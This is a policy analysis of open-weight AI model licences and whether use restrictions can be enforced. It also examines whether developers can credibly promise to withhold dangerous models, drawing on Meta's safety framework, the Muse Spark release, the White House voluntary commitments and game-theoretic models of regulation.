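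Use-based licences forbid listed activities. The best-known family is RAIL (Responsible AI Licenses), and one RAIL licence bans using the model to give medical advice. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found RAIL licences on 12.1% of models on Hugging Face and open source licences on 61.5%. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined 500 models and found that 61.4% had permissive licences and 17.8% had custom licences that included a use policy. A developer can't easily combine a permissive licence with a separate use policy, because the policy conflicts with the broad rights the licence has already granted.

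| Licence | What the user must do | When permission ends |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Keep the licence text and copyright notice | No clause on this |
| Apache 2.0 | Keep the text and notices, and mark changed files | Copyright permission is irrevocable, but patent rights end if the user sues over patents in the work |
| OpenMDW-1.1 | Keep the text and notices | All rights end if the user sues claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright |
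| Kimi K3 | Keep the notices, obey the law, sign an agreement if a large host, and display the model's name in very large products | No clause on this |
| Meta's Llama licences | Follow a list of banned uses and pass the terms on | Meta may end it if the user breaks the terms |

None of these licences has a clause that lets the developer withdraw permission at will from someone who keeps to the terms. MIT and K3 are the least certain, because a developer could argue that it can revoke permission it gave for free. A firm that had spent money in reliance on that permission would have a good reply. OpenMDW's clause could apply to a newspaper that runs a model internally and then sues because the model copied its articles. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat, told TechTarget that some people may think the copyright part of that clause goes too far.

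### Does anyone own the numbers?

Licences like these normally rest on copyright. Copying a program without permission is infringement, so its owner can attach conditions to the permission and sue anyone who copies the program without meeting them, including someone the owner has never dealt with. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that American copyright law probably doesn't protect weights.

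One argument against copyright in model weights is that copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office won't register material if a machine determined its expressive content, even if a person gave the machine instructions. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automatic process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. A second argument is that copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are basically a procedure for turning an input into an output.

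Copyright protects programs in machine code, which are also long strings of numbers that people can't read, so one could object that it should protect weights too. Henderson and Lemley answer that machine code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, while nobody wrote the weights. Copyright probably covers the small program that runs the model, but users can run the model with a different program.

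A developer could also claim that its weights contain text it owns, perhaps after training the model to memorise some. But authors and musicians make a similar argument when they sue AI companies, so a developer that made this claim would help its opponents.

No court appears to have decided since then whether a developer owns copyright in its weights. The recent rulings concern whether weights contain copies of other people's works. In a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained memorised song lyrics. Days earlier, London's High Court had ruled that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. The London case was on appeal in February 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright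 Cases* (2026). The Munich court issued another ruling on July 31, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?* (2026) describes that ruling as preliminary.

A developer can give permission only for what it owns, so if a model's weights contain someone else's lyrics, even an irrevocable licence from the developer wouldn't stop the songwriter from suing. In the K3 licence, Moonshot disclaims any warranty against infringement, so the user carries that risk.

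If Henderson and Lemley are right, the developer loses control over how people use the weights, but users gain security. If users don't need permission to copy the weights, the developer can't stop them by withdrawing it. The promise of continued availability would then be safer than the licence makes it, at least for users who never signed a contract.

### What contract can reach

A contract can forbid things that copyright doesn't, but it binds only the people who agreed to it. Users have to click to accept the terms before they can download Llama from Meta's official page. Other people re-upload models with the terms changed or missing, and someone who downloads one of those copies has no agreement with Meta. Meta might sue the uploader if it could find them and show what it had lost.

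Some developers try to ensure that everyone who receives a model also receives its licence terms. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, requires anyone who passes on its model to include the agreement, and to put "MiniMax" at the start of the name of any model they make from it. This works as long as everyone complies, but if one person leaves the agreement out, the next person may never learn that it existed.

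A contract can also be unenforceable between the parties who made it. In the United States, copyright is federal law and contract is mostly state law, and federal law overrides state law where they conflict (preemption). Some courts therefore refuse to enforce a contract that gives a company copyright-like control over something Congress left free to copy.

Courts disagree about how far copyright law overrides contract terms. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court upheld a term against commercial use of a database, reasoning that copyright law almost never overrides an agreement between two parties. In 2022, another appeals court rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius that Google had breached its ban on copying by displaying its transcriptions. In 2024, a California judge rejected a similar claim by the social network X against a company that collected and sold X's public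 posts. The judge objected that X was creating a private copyright system through terms it had imposed on hundreds of millions of people.

Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to be the least likely to survive under this doctrine. Even fairly strict courts usually uphold a promise to pay. Bans on harmful uses fall somewhere in between, because a rule against impersonating people, for example, protects something other than the right to copy.

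### When breaking the terms pays

A user who cares only about money obeys a licence if the expected penalty, which is the probability of detection times the penalty, is at least the gain from breaking the terms. Suppose a large hosting company would gain $5 million by selling access to a model without the required agreement. The developer would notice with probability 0.9, since the host has to advertise the model to sell it, and the penalty would be $10 million. The expected penalty is $9 million, so the host signs the agreement.

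The other figures in this table are also invented.

| User | Gain from breach | Chance of detection | Penalty if caught | Expected penalty | Obeys? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large host | $5 million | 0.9 | $10 million | $9 million | Yes |
| Same host, if a court would enforce the term half the time | $5 million | 0.9 | $5 million on average | $4.5 million | No |
| Anonymous user | $1,000 | 0.0001 | $100,000 | $10 | No |
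| Foreign army | $1 million | 0.5 | $0 | $0 | No |

Raising the penalty does little to deter the anonymous user. It would have to reach $10 million to offset a gain of $1,000, and few people could pay that.

The second row is more worrying for developers. The host obeys only if it thinks a court is at least 56% likely to enforce the term, and Henderson and Lemley's doubts could easily push its estimate below that. But the host may also want early access to the next model or help with running this one, and the developer can refuse both without going to court. If the chance of enforcement is only 30%, the host still obeys as long as that cooperation is worth at least about $2.6 million to it.

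The developer must also be willing to sue. Suppose a lawsuit costs $1 million and has an even chance of winning $10 million, for an expected gain of $4 million. If nine other hosts pay the developer $3 million each, all of them could stop paying after a public defeat, which adds an expected loss of $13.5 million. The developer would therefore rather settle quietly or do nothing, and a host that works this out has less reason to fear a lawsuit.

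Developers also have reason to avoid court because most of them trained their models on material from websites, sometimes against those sites' terms. Henderson and Lemley think a developer that sued over its own terms would make an unsympathetic plaintiff and might produce a ruling that weakened such terms everywhere. As of December 2024, they knew of no developer that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms, even where misuse was obvious. Meta did send takedown requests over unofficial copies of the first Llama in 2023, but it gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the requests. When people used open image models to make intimate pictures of others without consent, San Francisco's city attorney, rather than the models' developers, sued the websites involved.

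### What happens to the terms downstream

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether projects follow the licences of the models they use. It traced licences from 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face into 136,375 projects on GitHub, and counted a violation in 35.5% of the 362,424 links it examined between a model and a project that used it. Most bans on particular uses are in special machine-learning licences. Only 0.4% of the projects that used a model with one of these had a licence of the same kind, and nearly all the rest had a permissive one.

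That 35.5% depends heavily on the counting rules. When Jewitt and colleagues applied two existing sets of compatibility rules to the same links, they got 1.1% and 3.2%. Their own rules are stricter because many machine-learning licences require an application to include the model's original terms, a requirement that rules written for ordinary software leave out. This is a fair reading of those licences, but a programmer who puts an MIT licence on their own code hasn't necessarily claimed that the model is also under MIT. The study measures missing licence terms and can't show how many projects did anything the model's licence banned.

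The violations suggest that many application developers aren't weighing gains against penalties. Choosing a different licence for the project would have resolved 86.4% of the conflicts. Few people gain anything from leaving out a text file, so the violators most likely didn't read the terms or didn't think anyone would care.

Licences also tend to become more permissive as models are derived from other models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* ranked licences by how early they tend to appear in a family of models. Seven of the first eight were commercial or otherwise restrictive, mostly versions of the Gemma and Llama licences. A person who downloads a derivative relicensed in this way may see only a permissive label. MiniMax's terms are meant to close this gap in the contract chain.

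Even permissive licence terms are often missing. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) collected 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application and examined the 28,724 in which every link had a permissive label. Of the 4,077 models in those chains, 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Where a model came with proper notices, only 5.75% of the applications kept them. By contrast, 74.2% of GitHub applications included both the text and a copyright notice for their own licences.

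Jewitt and colleagues warn that people who use a model released without its licence text may have no valid permission. A developer that had labelled its own model "Apache-2.0" would probably struggle to persuade a court that users lacked permission, but the risk is more serious if someone else uploaded the model or got the label wrong. In *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape*, cross (2026) points out that the page for one model from the Chinese institute BAAI at times named a different licence from the one in the file. A firm should save a copy of the licence file on the day it downloads the weights.

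### Llama and the Chinese military

The best-known test of a use restriction involved Meta's ban on military use. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutions linked to China's army had described a military tool, ChatBIT, based on an early Llama model. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. Özcan and colleagues conclude from the allegations that access to the weights matters more than legal restrictions on them.

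If the allegation is true, Meta could detect the breach from the researchers' published work. But it had no realistic way to penalise a foreign army, so the expected penalty was zero however good the evidence. The army also had no account for Meta to close and no reason to want its cooperation. With a tool that tracked every use of Llama, Meta would have learned of the breach sooner but still had no way to stop it.

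### Are revenue terms more credible than bans?

A developer gains more from suing a large host over a revenue term than from suing a misuser, and recent licences suggest that developers see it this way. Moonshot's K3 licence lists no banned uses and asks users only to comply with the law, but it defines in some detail the hosting businesses that must sign an agreement. When Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, it dropped the use policy and the limit on large companies that had come with Llama, according to Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models*. It kept a revenue term for the much larger Muse Spark.

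The legal advantage is less certain. Henderson and Lemley are most confident about promises to pay, but neither Moonshot's clause nor Meta's is quite a promise to pay. Each requires a large host to sign a second contract, which would contain that promise. A host that never signs has broken only the public licence, which has all the weaknesses described above. Judges might prefer a ban on deception to a revenue term, since the California judge counted X's wish to be paid against the company.

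Moonshot's clause covers "derivative works" of K3 but doesn't define them, which gives hosts another way to avoid it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* notes that the term is much vaguer for models than for software, and could include a model trained on another model's answers. A host could train a smaller model on K3's answers, sell access to that model, and argue that the clause doesn't apply.

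Databricks, which sells data and AI services to businesses, forbids its customers to use Kimi models to build competing ones, a restriction that isn't in the public K3 licence. It probably agreed this with Moonshot, although the terms don't say so. The restriction binds customers through their contracts with Databricks, so a customer that downloaded K3 for itself would not face it.

Other visible firms have been careless. Cursor used Kimi in Composer 2 without crediting it. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* reports that days later, in March 2026, the Japanese company Rakuten released a model built on DeepSeek V3 after deleting its MIT licence file. Outsiders noticed both cases, which supports the high detection probability for large companies. But a developer loses little from a missing credit, so these cases don't show what Moonshot would do about a host that owed it millions.

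Revenue terms are therefore more credible mainly because developers can detect a breach and have a reason to act on it. No public lawsuit has yet shown that a court would enforce these terms.

### What bans do for people who obey them

Supporters of use restrictions can reply that most firms don't calculate the odds of getting caught. A company's lawyers read the licence and tell the company not to do what it forbids. A clause can guide such a firm even if no court would enforce it.

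Platforms can also act on a licence without going to court. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed models relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, including one called "XiJinPing Singing". According to the paper, staff cited a section of the underlying project's licence to justify the removal in a public takedown decision. The removal only affected copies on that platform, and the example shows that people can use such clauses for purposes other than safety.

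Because careful firms obey licences, broad bans can deter legitimate uses. A hospital whose lawyers find a clause against medical advice may give up a useful tool, while someone selling fake cures ignores the clause. Henderson and Lemley found that models from companies with restrictions on professional advice still answered medical, financial and legal questions, so the companies weren't enforcing those terms even where they could. Fontana complains that the use restrictions in custom licences may be well meant but are hard to interpret. A developer that wants to guide careful firms would do better with a short list of specific bans, such as a ban on making intimate images of real people without their consent, which those firms can follow without giving up legitimate work.

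## Can a developer credibly promise to withhold a dangerous model?

Licence terms rarely stop the people most likely to misuse a model, so a developer worried about misuse may decide to keep its weights private. A developer fulfils a promise to release a model once it puts the weights online, but it can break a promise to withhold them at any time, perhaps under new managers or when money runs short.

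Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that a developer gives in and publishes. The chance that it is still withholding the model is 54% after a year and 29% after two. The penalty for publishing also has to outweigh the strongest temptation during that period. If publishing would normally gain the developer 2, but 12 in a month when a competitor overtakes it, a penalty of 5 deters it only until that month. By contrast, the penalty for breaking a promise to release a model only has to outweigh the temptation on the due date.

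A promise to withhold a model temporarily may be enough if the developer uses the delay to find out how dangerous the model is, or if other people use the delay to prepare.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose a model is worth 10 to its users in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it has a serious flaw, which would cause harm of 150 once the weights are public. The developer can publish the weights now, or it can wait one period, test the model, and publish only if it finds no flaw. It can also host the model during that period, in which case a flaw would cause harm of 20 before the developer withdrew the model.

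Publishing now has a use value of 20 and an expected harm of 15, so it is worth 5. Waiting gives up the first period's use value of 10 but avoids the harm, and there is a 90% chance of getting the second period's 10, so it is worth 9. Hosting first is worth 17, because the first period has a use value of 10 and an expected harm of 2, and the second is again worth 9.

These figures assume that one period is long enough to find any flaw. The ranking changes if the developer finds only half of them.

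| Choice | Developer finds every flaw | Developer finds half |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 5 | 5 |
| Wait, then publish if no flaw turns up | 9 | 2 |
| Host, then publish if no flaw turns up | 17 | 10 |

If the developer's tests are weak, waiting is worse than publishing at once, because the developer gives up half the benefit and may still publish a flawed model. Waiting is better than publishing at once only if the developer would find at least 71% of flaws, while hosting the model first is better if the developer would find about 14%.

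In the example, hosted use is also worth as much as use of downloaded weights. This overstates its value to people who need to keep their data private or change the model. But even if hosted use were worth only 3 in the first period, hosting first would still beat waiting, by 10 to 9, as long as the developer finds every flaw.

These sums include everyone's gains and losses, while a developer usually bears only part of the harm. Suppose it receives the full value of use and bears a tenth of the harm. Publishing now is worth 18.5 to the developer, waiting 9 and hosting first 18.8. It would prefer waiting to publishing now only if it bore at least 73% of the harm, but it would prefer hosting first to publishing now if it bore only about 8%. A promise to host a model before publishing it is therefore much easier to believe than a promise to keep it from everyone.

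### Staged release

Staged release means making a model available in steps and checking for problems before each one. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's safety policy of April 2026, lists five steps: release to Meta's own staff, to vetted outsiders, to a small percentage of users, to the public through Meta's products, and as open weights. Meta can reverse every step except the last. Özcan and colleagues recommend a similar approach for the whole industry, with developers opening a model only when they have credible evidence that they can control its risks.

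A developer that hosts a model can see how people use and misuse the original version, but it learns much less about what they could do by retraining it, since most customers can only send requests. The developer therefore also needs to attack its own model by fine-tuning it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The hosted stage also has to last long enough for the developer to notice and investigate misuse. Chinese developers often publish weights within two weeks of announcing a model, which leaves little time for this.

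A developer may also host the model and never publish it. In the example, hosting the model in both periods is worth 17, the same as publishing it in the second, and hosting is safer if tests miss some flaws. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer that stops at hosting is being cautious or just wants the fees. Keeping a profitable model private is therefore weak evidence that a developer would withhold a dangerous model that few people would pay to use.

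### When a rival may publish first

Now suppose that, with probability q, a rival publishes an equivalent model during the first period, with the same flaw if there is one. If the rival publishes, the expected harm is 15 whatever the developer does, so waiting is worth 9 − 15q. Publishing now is still worth 5, so it beats waiting once q is above about 0.27. Three rivals with a 10% chance each are just enough to reach that figure. Hosting first is worth 17 − 15q, so it remains better than publishing now until q reaches 0.8.

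This calculation assumes that a second model with the same flaw adds no harm, that the rival doesn't take the developer's users, and that the developer never publishes a model it knows is flawed. It also counts the harm done by the rival's model but not the value people get from using it. The result depends on this last assumption. If the rival's users also get 10 in each period, the outcome is worth 5 when only the rival publishes, the same as when the developer publishes now. Waiting is then worth 9 − 4q, which is never less than 5.

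The chance that a rival will publish a similar model makes withholding less useful to the public, but does not make it worse than publishing. A developer that publishes early because a rival might do so is mainly trying to get the users for itself.

Developers may also disagree about the danger. In the example, a developer that puts the chance of a flaw below about 7% would rather publish than wait, even if it has no rivals. If several developers have equivalent models and their estimates vary around the true chance of 10%, the most optimistic one may publish and so make the decision for all of them.

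Once a rival has published a model, the marginal risk of another release is lower, and a developer that promised only to avoid adding to existing danger may be free to publish. But two models with the same test scores can differ in how easy they are to misuse. For example, Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers, while Moonshot recommends dozens of accelerator chips for Kimi K3. Even if the two models were equally capable, publishing Spark would give the same capabilities to people who could not afford to run K3. An estimate of marginal risk should include the cost and skill needed to use each model.

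### Why a laggard opens and a leader doesn't

A developer's willingness to withhold a model may depend on its position relative to its competitors. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models AI development as a race. A developer that opens its model makes progress because outsiders repair and extend it, and because openness improves the developer's reputation, which helps it recruit. Its rivals also make progress because they can learn from the model and build on it. Each developer's payoff is its own progress minus that of its best rival.

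When there are two developers, opening a model is worthwhile for a developer if it gains more than its rival does. Suppose the leader starts at 10 and the laggard at 6, and each would gain 2 by opening its own model. The laggard's model would help the leader by 1 and the leader's would help the laggard by 4, so opening is worthwhile only for the laggard.

| Who opens | Leader's progress | Laggard's progress | Leader's advantage |
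|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Only the laggard | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Only the leader | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Both | 13 | 12 | 1 |

The laggard opens its model regardless of what the leader does, because doing so narrows the gap by 1. The leader keeps its model closed, because opening it would reduce its advantage by 2.

When there are more than two developers, each compares itself only with its strongest rival, so it loses nothing by helping weaker rivals until one of them catches up with the strongest. Suppose a third developer would gain 2 by opening completely, which would also raise the leader from 10 to 11 and the runner-up from 8 to 12. If it can open partly, with all gains in proportion, it opens two thirds of the way, because the runner-up then catches the leader and any further opening would help the runner-up more than the third developer. Mladenovic and colleagues treat publishing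 only the weights as this kind of partial opening.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay that opposes restrictions on open models, says American companies are converging on keeping their frontier models closed and releasing less advanced ones openly. Recent releases fit this pattern. OpenAI published gpt-oss two days before launching GPT-5, its stronger closed model. Meta had already launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, when it released Muse Spark's weights in October 2026. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta wants to keep Wonder proprietary, and that its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance.

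The model has no term for harm, so neither developer in it withholds anything for safety. The leader stays closed to protect its lead, and the laggard opens because its payoff includes no reason to stay closed. If opening also reduced the laggard's payoff by more than 1, for example through lawsuits after an attack, it would stay closed. A laggard's promise to withhold is therefore credible only if an outside penalty backs it. A leader's promise adds little because the leader would stay closed anyway, and its motives will change if it falls behind.

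Mladenovic and colleagues describe the race as winner-takes-all, but their payoff doesn't quite match that, because a laggard gains by cutting the gap from 4 to 3 even though it is still behind. Real developers also earn money from customers without being first. In the example, the leader would open too if it cared less than half as much about its rival's progress as about its own.

The paper's claim about the public interest also needs correcting. Mladenovic and colleagues measure social welfare by total progress and state a condition under which an equilibrium maximises it. The two-developer example meets that condition, yet total progress is 19 when only the laggard opens and 25 when both do. (Whether 25 is better also depends on what people do with the progress.)

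A more serious limitation for studying promises to withhold a model is that the gains from each release are independent. In the two-developer game, neither side's decision depends on what the other does, so the game can't describe a company that releases a model because its rivals have. Mark Zuckerberg gave roughly that reason in August 2026, when, according to Fortune (2026), he presented Meta's return to open models as critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose models were getting close to the American frontier. Mladenovic and colleagues leave to future work the study of public statements that carry some commitment.

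### What Meta's framework commits it to

Some companies publish safety frameworks that say which dangers they will test for and how they will respond to the results. Under its April 2026 framework, Meta gives each of its most advanced models a risk level before adding safeguards. Meta rates a model High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a listed catastrophic scenario, such as moderately skilled people acquiring a known biological weapon. It rates a model Critical if developing it further could do so, or if release would be essential to such a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk.

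Meta tests models more strictly if it may publish them. It has to consider attackers who can retrain the model, so it trains the model in dangerous fields itself to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it.

Some of the rules are specific. For example, if a model can solve at least 75% of simple hacking challenges in any category within ten attempts, Meta provisionally treats the model as High and does not release it in that form until the company has run harder tests. Schelling would probably have approved of this rule because it sets a numerical threshold with an automatic consequence. Outsiders can run similar tests once the weights are public, but by then it is too late to stop the release.

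The corresponding example for biology is less useful because it relies on refusals, which fine-tuning can remove almost completely. Meta would require a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time under typical attacks. Meta says it may demand more where the form of release increases the risk, and it would have to do so for open weights.

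The April version replaced one from February 2025, and Meta lists the main changes in a log.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for a High or Critical model | Would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Could "substantially contribute" to one |
| Response to a High model | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Response to a Critical model | "Stop" | "Develop with Mitigations" |

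The new test covers more models, since a model can contribute to an attack without being essential to it, but the required response is weaker. Meta may now release a High model if it has confirmed that its safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". These safeguards can include filters and account bans for a hosted model, but they have to survive retraining if the weights are open. Few known safeguards do, so if Meta applied its own description of attackers strictly, "Deploy with mitigations" would often still mean keeping the weights private. Meta could publish almost any model if it instead accepted the model's refusals as a sufficient safeguard.

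The framework appears to have no clause that relaxes these rules when a rival publishes a similar model. Its definition of a catastrophic outcome also makes such an exception harder to justify, because the outcome must be "net new", meaning that nobody could achieve it with existing tools without general-purpose AI. A rival's open-weight model therefore doesn't raise the baseline, and a series of small increases in danger still adds up to a large one. This is stricter than the informal standard in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), whose sources said Meta wanted to be sure open versions of its models didn't add new levels of risk.

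A clause that lets a developer publish a dangerous model once a rival has done so would weaken the promise to withhold it. If every developer had such a clause, a single release would free them all. Suppose five developers make this promise and each has a 10% chance of publishing in a given year for reasons unrelated to the others. The chance that all five withhold their models that year is only 59%. But without the clause, a developer may have to keep weights private long after doing so protects anyone, and it will then be tempted to abandon the whole framework.

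Meta can also loosen its rules without such a clause. It reviews the framework at least once a year, considers changes in the wider industry, and may drop scenarios that no longer meet its criteria. Two of its own executives confirm the new version. Meta has to publish and explain the change, so critics can compare the two versions. That may embarrass Meta, but this is a small penalty compared with the income at stake in a major release.

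### Muse Spark's move from closed to open

Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, and it went through most of these stages that year. Meta (2026) reported in July that the next version, Spark 1.1, reached the High level before safeguards because tests had not ruled out dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry or hacking. Meta concluded that several layers of safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", and released the model in hosted form.

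In October, Meta published the weights of a version of Spark 1.2 that had received extra safety training. Fortune had described Spark 1.2 in August as Meta's most advanced model on the market. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the released model met the company's framework's thresholds for release. The announcement refers to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" instead of April's Advanced AI Scaling Framework, so the thresholds may have changed too.

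A hosted Spark 1.1 and a downloadable version of 1.2 need different safeguards. Spark 1.2 may have scored lower on tests of dangerous capabilities, Meta's extra training may have held up when its testers retrained the model, or Meta may have accepted safeguards that an attacker could remove. In its announcement, Meta referred to "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" but did not mention retraining. It put detailed results in the documentation released with the model, but said a full evaluation report would be "available soon". Anyone who found a mistake in that report would find it after the weights were public. If the model were only hosted, Meta could still act on the finding.

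Meta broke no promise to withhold a model here. It said in the spring that Spark was unsuitable for open sourcing, and Zuckerberg pledged in 2025 to be careful, as quoted by Fortune (2025), but neither statement set a test for which models Meta would keep private. Meta has since committed itself to even less on some models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that when Meta launched Spark 1.3 in September 2026, it would not say whether it would publish the weights. This left Meta free to decide later, but firms that wanted the weights couldn't plan for them, and people who feared their release had no assurance.

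### Should developers decide in advance?

Downstream companies want binding release promises, but a developer that makes one gives up the value of waiting. In the two-period example, a binding promise to publish now leaves the developer 4 worse off than waiting and 12 worse off than hosting the model first.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue against any promise to publish weights regardless of the risks. They want developers to compare the costs and benefits of each release. They also point out that people can improve a model after release, with better tools or further training, so tests at release may understate what it will eventually do. For the most dangerous abilities, they propose an international agreement never to publish models that match expert virologists. Their limit depends only on what a model can do, so a developer couldn't get around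 it by claiming that its safeguards were good enough. (Wang's approval, as Meta's AI chief, is now part of that company's release process.)

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that withholding won't prevent misuse forever, but they value it because it gives governments time to prepare. In the two-period example, when tests find only half of flaws, waiting was worth 2, less than publishing at once. If defenders use the delay to halve the harm from a flaw, waiting is worth 5.75 and is again better than publishing at once.

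The essay in AI Frontiers argues that developers should be free to publish powerful models unless there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Banks can also help prevent harm by blocking payments, and DNA suppliers can refuse dangerous orders. Keeping the best models closed would make users and public agencies depend on a few companies whose systems they can't inspect or adapt.

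Both sides would require or accept outside evaluation before a release, and neither wants developers to publish everything. They disagree mostly about how likely serious harm is and how much harm dependence on closed models does. In the two-period example, hosting first beats publishing now by 12 if the chance of a flaw is 10%, but by only 1.2 if the chance is 1%. Someone who puts the harm to society from a period of dependence on closed models at 2 should therefore host first at 10% and publish now at 1%.

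The evidence has also changed since August 2025, when the essay claimed that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Less than a year later, Meta tested Spark 1.1 before safeguards were applied and could no longer rule out that the model would contribute substantially to catastrophic misuse. That result still isn't enough to be confident that the model would cause harm, so a developer that followed the essay might publish such a model, while one that followed Hendrycks and colleagues would want more proof that it was safe.

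A developer can reasonably require confident evidence of danger before withholding a hosted model, because it can withdraw the model if the evidence arrives late. This rule suits open weights less well, because the clearest evidence of danger may be an attack by someone who already has the file. But this objection is much weaker if the developer would learn very little by delaying release.

People's general attitudes to openness do not reliably predict how they will judge a particular model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that some people who support opening today's models may oppose opening more capable ones later. It also found that people with the same priority can reach opposite conclusions. Some who care most about safety favour open models because more people can look for faults in them. A developer that wants the public to believe its promise to withhold a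 dangerous model should therefore name the abilities that would lead it to do so and the tests it would use to detect them.

### Making the decision harder to reverse

Deleting the weights is the closest a developer can come to making this promise irreversible. But the developer could still train a similar model later, and outsiders would struggle to confirm that no copies remained. Deletion also means giving up all income from the model, which few developers would do after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

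A developer that keeps the weights also has to protect them, because thieves and disloyal employees can publish a model it meant to withhold. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to limit access to the few staff who need it and to watch for insiders who believe that weights should be freely available. They don't expect companies to keep out the most capable governments, since trying could take years and drive away foreign researchers. If weights could help build weapons of mass destruction, they think public release could be far worse than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists could use the weights too. Meta's framework calls for tighter access to the weights of Critical models, but only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which leaves Meta room to decide that good security costs too much.

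A company could also give someone else a say in its decision. Zuckerberg said in August 2026 that Meta's independent board would be able to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether releases meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). This could make it harder for executives to weaken the criteria when a rival gets ahead. But a review is much less useful if it comes after the weights are public. To bind Meta, the board would have to see the test results before each release and have the power to stop it, and Meta would have to be barred from removing board members for using that power.

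## Can law make these promises binding?

A board that Meta set up can restrain Meta only as long as Meta allows it. A law doesn't need the developer's consent, so it could impose the outside penalty that most promises about weights lack. At first, the US government only asked companies to make public promises.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. These included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased weights and reporting on safety. The commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues. They carried no penalties, and the White House set up no system for checking compliance.

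In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its own documents showed that it met the indicator. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors.

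The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments, at 22.9%. Its three indicators concerned cybersecurity for weights, a programme for detecting disloyal insiders, and limits on which staff could reach the weights. Ten companies scored zero. (The paper's abstract gives 17% and eleven zeros, which would be right if Palantir had scored nothing, but the detailed scores give Palantir full marks.)

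A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company might protect its weights well but say little about it to avoid helping thieves. Outsiders can't distinguish that company from a careless one, so they have little reason to believe either. Wang and colleagues note that at least one company met each of these indicators publicly, which suggests that the others could disclose more without much risk.

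The companies did best where keeping the promise also helped them sell. All 16 reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' usual practices were already closer to the commitments. The study can't show whether signing changed what any company did.

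### Which firms should a safety rule cover?

A legal requirement can also backfire if it applies to the wrong firm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this by adapting the same researchers' earlier fine-tuning game. A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety, called a floor, for the developer, the specialist or both. In the simplest version, the rest of the game is the same as before, except that safety replaces performance.

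Suppose revenue is twice the final level of safety, and the developer and the specialist split it equally, so each receives an amount equal to final safety. Adding x of safety costs x². The developer's safety floor applies to the model it hands over, and the specialist's applies to the finished product.

| Floor | Developer builds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
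|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 0.9 on the specialist | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.090 |
| 1.1 on the specialist | 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.097 | 0 |
| 0.55 on the developer | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.748 | 0.800 |
| 0.55 on the developer, 1.1 on the specialist | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.798 | 0.798 |

Without a law, final safety is 1.0. A legal floor of 0.9 on the specialist alone reduces it to 0.9, even though the product already exceeded that floor. The developer knows that the specialist must now reach 0.9 whatever happens, and that the specialist would rather do all the work than lose the business. So the developer invests nothing and earns more than before.

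Any floor on the specialist between 0.75 and 1.0 has this effect here. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a range exists in every game of this type where both sides get part of the revenue. The range is wider when the developer's share is larger. A stricter floor of 1.1 does raise safety, but the developer then does just enough to keep the specialist in business and takes all the profit.

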